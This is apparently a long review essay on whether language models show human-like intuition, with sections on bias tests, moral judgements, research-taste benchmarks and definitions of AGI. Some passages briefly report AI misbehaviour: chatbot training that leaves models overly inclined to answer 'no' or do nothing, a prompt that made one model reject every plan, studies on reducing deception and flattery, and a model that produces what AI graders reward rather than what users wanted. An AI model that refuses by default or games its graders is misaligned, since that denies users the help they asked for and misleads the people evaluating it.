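If language models acquire intuition from experience as people do, their quick answers should be right and wrong on roughly the same questions as ours. That similarity should break down when the questions are reworded if models have learned only how people write. Psychologists have spent decades collecting questions on which people's first answer is wrong, and these can help to test the two predictions.

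### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each suggest a wrong answer. Models had probably met the original questions in their training text, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 150 new ones. They gave them to OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 500 people, and dropped 45 people who admitted using a language model or other help. One of the questions, slightly reworded, is:

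> A colony of bats lives in a cave and doubles in number every day. After 60 days it fills the cave. After how many days did it fill half of the cave?

It is tempting to halve 60. But a colony that doubles daily reaches half its final size just one day before the end, so the answer is 59. These are the results for all 150 questions, leaving out other kinds of mistake:

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
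|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The smallest models made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. GPT-1, for example, answered the bat question with "a lot". Larger models understood the questions well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answers, and did so more often than people. These human-like errors nearly disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

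The newer models did better partly because they usually wrote out their working. But GPT-4 got 88 per cent right when it had to answer at once, so its quick answers had improved too. Practice may explain some of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues put seven solved examples before each doubling question, davinci-003's accuracy rose from 12 to 92 per cent. However, all of these questions are solved by subtracting one from the total, which a model can learn to do without learning anything about growth.

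The results from another set of 50 questions are harder to dismiss, because no single trick solves them all. Each question contains a false assumption. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, and people who answer "Gaudí" have overlooked that the church is in Barcelona. People fell for 64 per cent of the questions, and davinci-003 fell for 72 per cent even though the researchers had checked that it knew the relevant facts. GPT-4 spotted 88 per cent of the false assumptions, compared with 26 per cent for people.

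### What newer models get wrong

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that Jev, the fast model that chooses between listed answers and writes nothing, got 99 per cent of the same 150 questions right. It also got 96 per cent right on control questions in which the obvious answer is correct. A model that had merely learned to distrust obvious answers would have failed these. Jev's task was easier than people's, since it could check four listed answers against the question while people had to produce their own. The questions had also been public for years, so Jev may have trained on them.

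*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) describes a test in which models played people with particular profiles. On one version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, people gave the tempting wrong answer 41.1 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, even when playing a person. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25.5 per cent of the time, and it missed the same questions most and least often as people did. But turning off thinking removed most of these errors, both for Sonnet 5 and for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In people, the tempting answer usually comes first and thinking corrects it. These two models gave it more often when they could think first, which suggests they were working out what a person would get wrong.

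Other biases also don't behave as the comparison with System 1 would predict. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave four families of models 30 short scenarios that test for six biases, and limited their thinking to between 0 and 8,192 tokens (pieces of text). Across 12,350 calls to the models, more thinking did not reliably reduce any bias. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, went in the same direction as in humans, and it was very strong. However, earlier research summarised in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that more reasoning can reduce biases overall. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that when reasoning models had to work out what other people believe, moderate deliberation worked best and long deliberation was associated with failure.

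Models also get some questions wrong that people find easy. One such question is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), someone posted this question on Mastodon after Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to the stated distance, which leads models to give the usual advice about short trips. One model's answer described the question as trickier than it sounds but still recommended walking.

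Answers to the car wash question depend heavily on the instructions around it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when given only a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it did so in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. The same model made no mistakes on the Cognitive Reflection Test. It could evidently work out that the car has to be at the car wash, but whether it did so depended on text that had nothing to do with cars. People also miss things when they are distracted, but it is hard to imagine a driver making this mistake 20 times out of 20.

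### Moral choices

Moral questions are useful here because people often react strongly to them and struggle to justify the reaction. In *A moral Turing test*, two GPT-3.5 models reproduced the well-known human tendency to be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several by an impersonal act, such as diverting a runaway trolley, than by pushing someone onto the track.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a less exact resemblance. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the dilemmas and added everyday ones from Reddit.

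People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that they cause by acting, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time when helping meant carrying on as before.

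The models also tended to answer "no". Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" is a contradiction. Rewording questions in this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, but shifted the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

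The fourth study gives a reason to doubt that models' omission bias is an exaggerated human intuition, although it looks like one. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text and the version trained further on data from psychology experiments had neither a strong omission bias nor the habit of saying "no". The version trained as a chatbot had both. If models had absorbed the bias from human writing, the text-prediction version should have had it too. The researchers think it came from companies' and users' ideas of good chatbot behaviour. A chatbot that learns to avoid recommending drastic steps could end up with much the same preference as a person who fears blame for acting, but for a different reason.

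### Quick associations and considered knowledge

People's first associations often contain stereotypes that they would reject on reflection. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, tested whether the same is true of language models by building maps of linked words. To represent fast thinking, they linked about 12,000 cue words to the first associations given by thousands of human volunteers and by two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Doctor", for example, might be linked to "sick" and "hospital". To represent deliberate thinking, they built two more maps, one linking each word to the words in its definition and the other linking it to its categories, synonyms and opposites.

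They then simulated how activity spreads through each map from words such as "woman" and "man" to 172 gender-stereotyped words. If "man" passes more activity to "doctor" than "woman" does, the map contains the stereotype. In the human maps, stereotypes were stronger in the free associations than in the definitions and categories, for all four topics the researchers tested. The models' maps showed no consistent pattern. Their categories and free associations also overlapped so much that the researchers could merge the two maps with little loss. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, the models tended to offer something like "table".

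However, the comparison is not quite fair. The human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English words, while the models wrote all of theirs in reply to prompts. If asked for the opposite of a chair, the volunteers might also have said a table. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones, so the study does not show that models in general lack separate stores of quick and considered knowledge.

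### Judging news sources

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose staff assess sites against written criteria. The models flagged between 85 and 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini were also too harsh, rejecting 35 and 32 per cent of the reliable sites respectively. Models wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others.

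The models did almost as well when they saw only a site's web address. On a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.78 from addresses and 0.86 from homepages, and GPT-4o mini got 0.77 and 0.79. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models rely on what they learned about each outlet in training instead of evaluating the page. They are probably right, but people also rely on what they already know about a source. The physicists who ignored John Clapham's article did so partly because they had never heard of the journal, and Collins counts this as expert judgement.

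Fifty people and a set of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five criteria out of six, read each site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, people's verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected every unreliable site, but they also rejected 77 per cent of the sites that people trusted, so their success with unreliable sites may reflect a tendency to reject most sites. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured openness about ownership, which people often ranked last, while people gave more weight to tone and writing quality.

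Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. One of them put the contrast more strongly in Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The experiment does not establish this, because it compares verdicts and stated criteria, which are indirect evidence of how either group reached its answers. The people in it also relied partly on tone and style, which are correlates of reliability. NewsGuard's staff, whose ratings counted as correct by definition, were following rules, not making snap judgements.

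### Knowing when to trust a quick answer

People often can't tell which of their hunches to trust. Kahneman, for example, felt sure about the officer candidates and was wrong. A judge is calibrated if their confidence matches their results, so that about 70 per cent of the answers they give with 70 per cent confidence are right. Someone who is 90 per cent sure but right 60 per cent of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

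*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) lists metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, among seven differences between people and models. The paper offers an argument for this, not a measurement, and some results point the other way. Bongard learned to give heads and tails equal chances after training on simulated outcomes. Jev's results on the trick questions and the controls show that it could usually tell when the obvious answer was safe. But both models produce probabilities or choices from a fixed list, and a chatbot that writes "I'm fairly sure" may be much less reliable.

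Moral questions have no agreed answers, so researchers can't check a model's calibration directly, but they can check whether its answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent chance of "yes" when asked about leaving the call and 30 per cent when asked about staying on it. You must do one or the other, so the two should add up to 100 per cent. They add up to only 50, and the shortfall comes from the form of the question.

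Such effects are common. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings of short texts from four models and found that naming a text's author shifted the ratings. People's ratings also shift when they know the author, sometimes with good reason, since the author can be evidence of a text's quality.

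*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. To separate the sources of yes-no bias, it independently varied the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The largest biases came almost entirely from the words "yes" and "no" and the order in which they appeared. Reversing the question alone revealed almost no bias in several of the newest models, but varying all three factors showed that they favoured one verdict whatever its label. Asking for more reasoning changed these effects without removing them.

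Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words, and had another model record them. These decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with a separate measure of each model's views on a graded scale. So the models seem to have fairly stable leanings, which a forced yes or no can distort. Some of the inconsistency that Cheung and colleagues found may therefore come from the answer format, although they tested older models.

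### Human-like scores and human-like processes

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 podcast interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell warned against reading too much into such tests. She described AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argued that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants researchers to adapt the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

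Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right. By changing the conditions, an investigator eventually found that Hans was watching his questioners, who tensed and relaxed without realising it. Hans could not answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer. The investigator could not have discovered this from Hans's scores alone.

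Mitchell's point applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. When davinci-003 answered "30 days", it made a mistake that people also make, but that does not show that it made the mistake for the same reason. Similarly, GPT-4's success does not show that it understood exponential growth.

A defender of machine intuition can accept all this. If intuition is quick judgement that comes from experience, its errors will depend on that experience. A person has moved a car many times and has rarely had to think about doubling, while a model has read a great deal about both but has never driven. We should then expect them to make different mistakes, as people with different training do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar case for reasoning, but leaves open whether models share the biases of human fast thinking. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying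 less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that having fewer human biases does not necessarily mean having better judgement.

This reply could be used to excuse any pattern of errors, so it is testable only if it rules something out. The obvious thing to rule out is a judgement that depends on the wording of a case rather than its content.

Researchers could test for this with new, unpublished questions. Models would answer in a single forward pass and without playing a person, since Sonnet 5 could produce human errors when it was playing one. Some versions of each question would keep the meaning but change the wording, the order of the options or the surrounding instructions. Others would change the meaning by altering only a few words. In the bat question, for instance, the colony could start from an almost empty cave and grow by the same number of bats every day instead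 of doubling, which would make 30 days about right. For news, researchers could put one outlet's articles under another's name.

A model that relies on wording would change its answer in the first kind of version and keep it in the second, as Sonnet 4.6 did when a longer prompt surrounded the car wash question. A model that recognises situations would do the reverse. If it also failed on the same questions as people and improved with the same kinds of practice, that would be good evidence that it has something like human intuition. If its answers followed the meaning but it made different errors from people, it would have a different kind of intuition, and people would have to learn separately when to trust it.

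## How well models judge research where no rule decides

Choosing what to research is a hard test of intuition. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in. They rely on it because nobody has time to try everything, and they find it hard to explain. Research also fits poorly with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which include quick, clear feedback. A researcher may take years to find out that an idea was poor, and hardly ever learns what the rejected ideas would have produced.

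Anyone testing a model's taste therefore has to decide what counts as a good choice. Some tests use experts' opinions as the standard, and models do badly on them. Others use results that a computer can score, and the best models now do better than experts on those.

### Expert opinion as the standard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experts about research proposals in AI safety. Much of that field concerns the risks of future systems, so nobody can yet check which ideas were right. The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 of the questions.

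Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals. A score of 1 meant a proposal was no better than typical chatbot output, and a 5 meant it could have come from a full-time researcher. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and scored again.

Before these discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for scores that a researcher gave after discussion and with strong confidence. Otherwise it was between 42 and 59 per cent. Recordings of the discussions show that in 17 per cent of cases researchers differed because one of them had misread the proposal. More often they had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work (23 per cent), or weighed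 importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21 per cent).

Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs in which one researcher, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a person would do, they compared each researcher's preferences with the scores of others who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. These agreed 77 per cent of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the worst scored about 41.

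### How much 92 pairs can show

A model that guesses will rarely score exactly 50 per cent. The typical size of the error due to chance is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of guessers would land within twice that distance of 50, so between 40 and 60 per cent. Fable 5 is at the upper edge. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would on average score about 60 per cent and the worst about 40, which is almost exactly the range that the team found. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same proposal can appear in several pairs and one odd judgement of it then affects all of them.

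Fable 5 probably has some ability, though. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could think for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it chose the experts' favourite 69 per cent of the time, which is unlikely to be luck. That would mean it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs, but that is a gain of only about three pairs.

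Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. This dependence on order counts against a model having recognised anything about the proposals themselves. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences did not reliably help. Some models used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The human figure of 77 per cent is also uncertain. It rests on 85 pairs, which gives a range of roughly 68 to 86 per cent, so the gap between people and Fable 5 is probably real. But the test compares a model working alone with researchers who had already talked to a colleague. It also leaves out the many comparisons on which experts disagreed, so the human figure describes people's judgement only on the clearest cases.

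Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, and two newer models scored near chance while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has so few pairs that a score in the forties could be bad luck.

Critics have objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to judge well. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal, and they sometimes judged work outside their own specialism. The models saw little beyond the proposals themselves and wrote at most a few thousand pieces of text. The physicists who dismissed Clapham's article also decided quickly, but they had worked in one field for years. Deciding carefully how to spend four months would usually involve reading the earlier work and perhaps trying something small, so the test measures first impressions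 better than taste as a whole.

### Sound plans and suitable methods

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models judge whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. The researchers took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and reduced each to its hypothesis and plan, without the results. They labelled each plan sound or unsound based on the soundness scores from the conference's reviewers, then asked 12 models to judge the plans.

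With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8 per cent of the sound plans, but also 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong. Approvals fell to 19.9 per cent of the unsound plans, but also to 36.2 per cent of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most balanced model under the ordinary prompt, rejected every plan under the stricter one.

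The stricter prompt mostly made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Each model's score is the average of the share of sound plans it approved and the share of unsound plans it rejected, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models averaged about 59 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 58 with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63 per cent to 69. A human reviewer would also become stricter if asked, but presumably not to the point of rejecting everything.

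The reviewers had an advantage over the models because they read whole papers and could see whether the experiments had worked. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models had. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. All 12 models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026.

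Models appear to be better at another part of research judgement, choosing a method for a given problem. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set 60 research projects across 11 sciences and scored each one at different levels of help. In one project, an agent had to predict how a physical system would develop. With full guidance, it received the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. At the next level, it was told only what kind of equation and what kinds of numerical method would suit. At the level after that, it received only the measurements and the goal.

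Across 18 combinations of models and the software that runs them, the average score was 50.91 with full guidance, 29.10 when agents were given the method but not the detailed procedure, and 26.62 when they also had to choose the method. Having to choose the method lowered the score by 2.48 points, about a tenth of the total drop. The abstract presents the total drop as evidence that AI is still far from doing research on its own, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure. The strongest system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly higher when it chose the method itself (51.60 against 49.57), though differences of that size occur between runs.

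This is only weak evidence of good taste. An agent that cannot carry out the right method gets little credit for choosing it, so a worse choice would barely lower its score. Turning a method into a procedure also requires judgement. Polanyi held that written instructions depend on unwritten knowledge in whoever follows them, and an agent that knows which method to use must still decide what settings to try and recognise when a result looks wrong.

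### Results that a computer can score

Models do much better when software can test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, got a score and proposed another. The rules disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

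For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on at least one of the faults were given up to eight hours each to propose ideas. They came up with 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities improved on the untrained model. Experienced researchers' first ideas often fail, so human taste is not a very high standard here.

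However, the comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. When the team gave agents a human idea to start from, they did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Human judgement about which direction to pursue therefore did not measurably improve the results, although both groups of agents had read the same literature first.

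Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, also let people revise. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or an expert designed experiments one after another and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a person or model needs to reach a given score, so matching an expert's score with half the computing means having twice the expert's taste. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempts. The uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end puts the model ahead. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

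Sherburn finds that this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have grown no faster than before, which suggests that they reach good results much sooner but that those results are not much better. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but the tasks came with the problem already chosen.

The clearest successes are in mathematics. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and has helped to solve long-open problems. Models had already disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. But GPT-6 Astra's successor scored below chance at choosing between safety proposals.

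### Whether search can replace taste

One explanation for this contrast is that a checker makes taste less necessary. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas would work. With four ideas, about as many as Chen and colleagues had from people for each fault, the chance of at least one success is 59 per cent. An agent whose ideas work a tenth as often, one time in fifty, is more likely to succeed if it can test 150 of them, with a chance of 95 per cent.

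Longer problems are different. If a proof needs 20 right choices in a row, someone who makes each choice correctly one time in ten would need about 10²⁰ attempts on average, which no computer could make, while someone who is right half the time would need about a million. A proof checker is only a limited help, because it can confirm that a step follows from the one before but not that the step leads anywhere useful. Lemmas can break a proof into shorter searches, but someone has to think of the right lemmas. A model that proves a famous conjecture must therefore have a fairly good sense of which steps are promising, just as AlphaGo's network had to suggest good moves for its search to work.

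The mathematician Terence Tao made the same comparison in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He described a "smell" by which mathematicians notice that an approach is going wrong, and said it was not clear how to give AI this ability. But he thought that game-playing programs had developed something like it for Go and chess, since they could judge a position well without being able to say why. If an AI could judge proof strategies in the same way, it could plan much better.

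The proofs of 2026 suggest that models have acquired much of this sense, at least for finding a way to a known goal. They don't show that it is as sharp as a mathematician's, because a model can try far more approaches than a person. The enormous length of the Riemann proof suggests that a great deal of labour also contributed. Finding a question worth answering is a different ability, and these results provide little evidence about it.

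There is some evidence from the social sciences that models are better at designing studies than at choosing research questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Search also depends on someone choosing what to measure. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that researchers can hand over tasks with a number to improve, but still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some problems, such as whether a safety technique will keep working with smarter models, are hard to put in that form. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when agents improved a model's score on only one test of a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other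 situations. It did carry over when they had to improve on three to five varied tests at once, so the agents' success depended on human judgement about which tests to use.

A system that searches hard for whatever scores well on a poor measure can do worse than a less capable one. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. These are impressions from use, not measurements, but they fit with the model's poor score on the safety proposals.

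### Whether agreement with experts measures taste

A model whose taste was better than the experts' would sometimes disagree with them, and TASTE would count that as a mistake. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher picks it with probability *r*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

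agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

For an agreement of 77 per cent, *r* is about 87 per cent. A perfect judge would therefore score only 87 per cent, because 13 per cent of the test's answers would be wrong. On the same assumptions, Fable 5, which scored 60 per cent, picks the better proposal about 64 per cent of the time. For the original agreement of 53 per cent, *r* is only 62 per cent, so a researcher reading alone would have done no better than Fable 5, although Fable 5 was tested on only the clearest pairs.

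The weak point is the assumption that the researchers make mistakes independently. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people with similar training may share the same prejudices. If so, they would often agree even when they were wrong, and a model could score well just by learning what is fashionable among them.

Citations avoid the need for a panel but have a similar problem. In 2025 another group of researchers took 38 papers on training language models with rewards and ranked them by how fast they had begun to gather citations. The group then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 choose between short descriptions of the ideas, two at a time and without results. All three were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, however the group worded the question. Even a good score would have been hard to interpret, because researchers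 also cite papers for being easy to build on or for coming from a well-known laboratory. The group itself considered citations a flawed measure.

Another way to test models' judgment is to compare their choices with people's in the middle of real work. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic did this with records of its research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the researcher's own in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. If these judges agree with one another as rarely as the safety researchers did before their discussions, their preferences are weak evidence of which step was better. Choosing a next step is also a smaller decision than choosing a topic.

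Later results provide a better standard, when there is time to wait for them. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends on a known date, give it proposals from just before that date, and check a few years later whether it had picked the ones that led to useful results. They would have to allow for ideas that nobody pursued, which have no results to compare. This could work in machine learning, where many results arrive within a year or two. For research on the safety of systems that do not exist yet, the wait would be longer, and until then the only standard is the judgement of experts, who often disagree.

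## What the main definitions of AGI require

A system might prove famous conjectures and still be poor at choosing which research to pursue. Whether it would count as AGI depends on the definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 as the title for a book.

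How a definition of AGI relates to intuition depends on three questions. Does it include tasks judged by unwritten standards, such as settling a dispute well? Does it consider how the system gets its results? Does it require the system to feel anything, as people do when they have a hunch?

### Paid work and skilled adults

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Much paid work depends on unspoken standards, as when a head teacher has to calm an angry parent or a lawyer has to sense when to settle. The definition counts such tasks as long as someone pays for them. It requires a system to work largely unaided, but doesn't otherwise restrict how it does the work or require it to feel anything. In 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's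 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper for Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed this and eight other definitions of AGI. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value, although a creative system might earn money from books or films. They also think a definition should not depend on whether anyone uses the system for work, since laws or customs could stop people from using a capable system.

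Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one as well as the top tenth. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. A Competent AGI has to at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which they think is close to what most earlier definitions meant.

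"Levels of AGI" recommends testing systems on tasks that people value in real life, and warns against choosing measures just because they are easy to automate. Some of these tasks would need human graders, who would apply many unspoken standards. A system must also be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. It would be bad at knowing when to ask if it could not tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

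Morris and colleagues do not consider how a system gets its results. They conclude that an AGI need not "think or understand in a human-like way" or be conscious, partly because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. They allow that research into the insides of neural networks may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that later definitions might use such measures.

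The newer framework by Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, divides human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It covers skills that people acquire through practice, but gives creativity no faculty of its own, partly because the quality of creative work is "highly subjective". Burnell and colleagues say that they care what a system does, not how it does it, but they depart from this slightly by adding that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. If two systems always reached the same valid conclusions, one of them by matching patterns, an assessor could only tell them apart by examining how they work internally.

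The two frameworks also compare systems with different people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of those adults cannot read an X-ray or tell whether a physics paper deserves attention, so a system that couldn't either would do no worse than the median. Morris and colleagues would compare the same system with radiologists and physicists, and it would fail. Whether a system needs expert intuition can therefore depend on the comparison group, even if the tasks stay the same.

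### A test built from the psychology of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The paper's test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It covers ten abilities worth 10 per cent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing new memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, the leading 2025 model tested, scored 57 per cent. Neither got any points for storing new memories.

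The psychological model is broader than the test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one version of it, including specialist knowledge of a field, touch, the sense of one's own movement, and skilled movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They also leave out "specialized economically valuable know-how", so the test excludes the fire commander's feel for a spongy roof, which is both a physical ability and specialist knowledge.

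Few of the points depend on unspoken standards. Writing well earns 3 points, common sense 2, and understanding what other people believe another 2. Musical judgement earns 1 and includes skills such as hearing which of two notes is higher. Working out unstated rules earns another point. Psychologists test this with a card game in which the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to discover the current rule, which changes without warning. The game tests, on a small scale, whether the player can learn from feedback what nobody has explained. GPT-5 got no points for working out unstated rules.

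Hendrycks and colleagues care to some extent how a system gets its results. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness, hiding the missing ability. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread everything it needs each time, and a model that recalls facts badly may look them up. But it is hard to say which workarounds should count as contortions. A reasoning model makes up for what it can't do in a single forward pass by writing out steps, and critics have asked why that isn't a contortion too.

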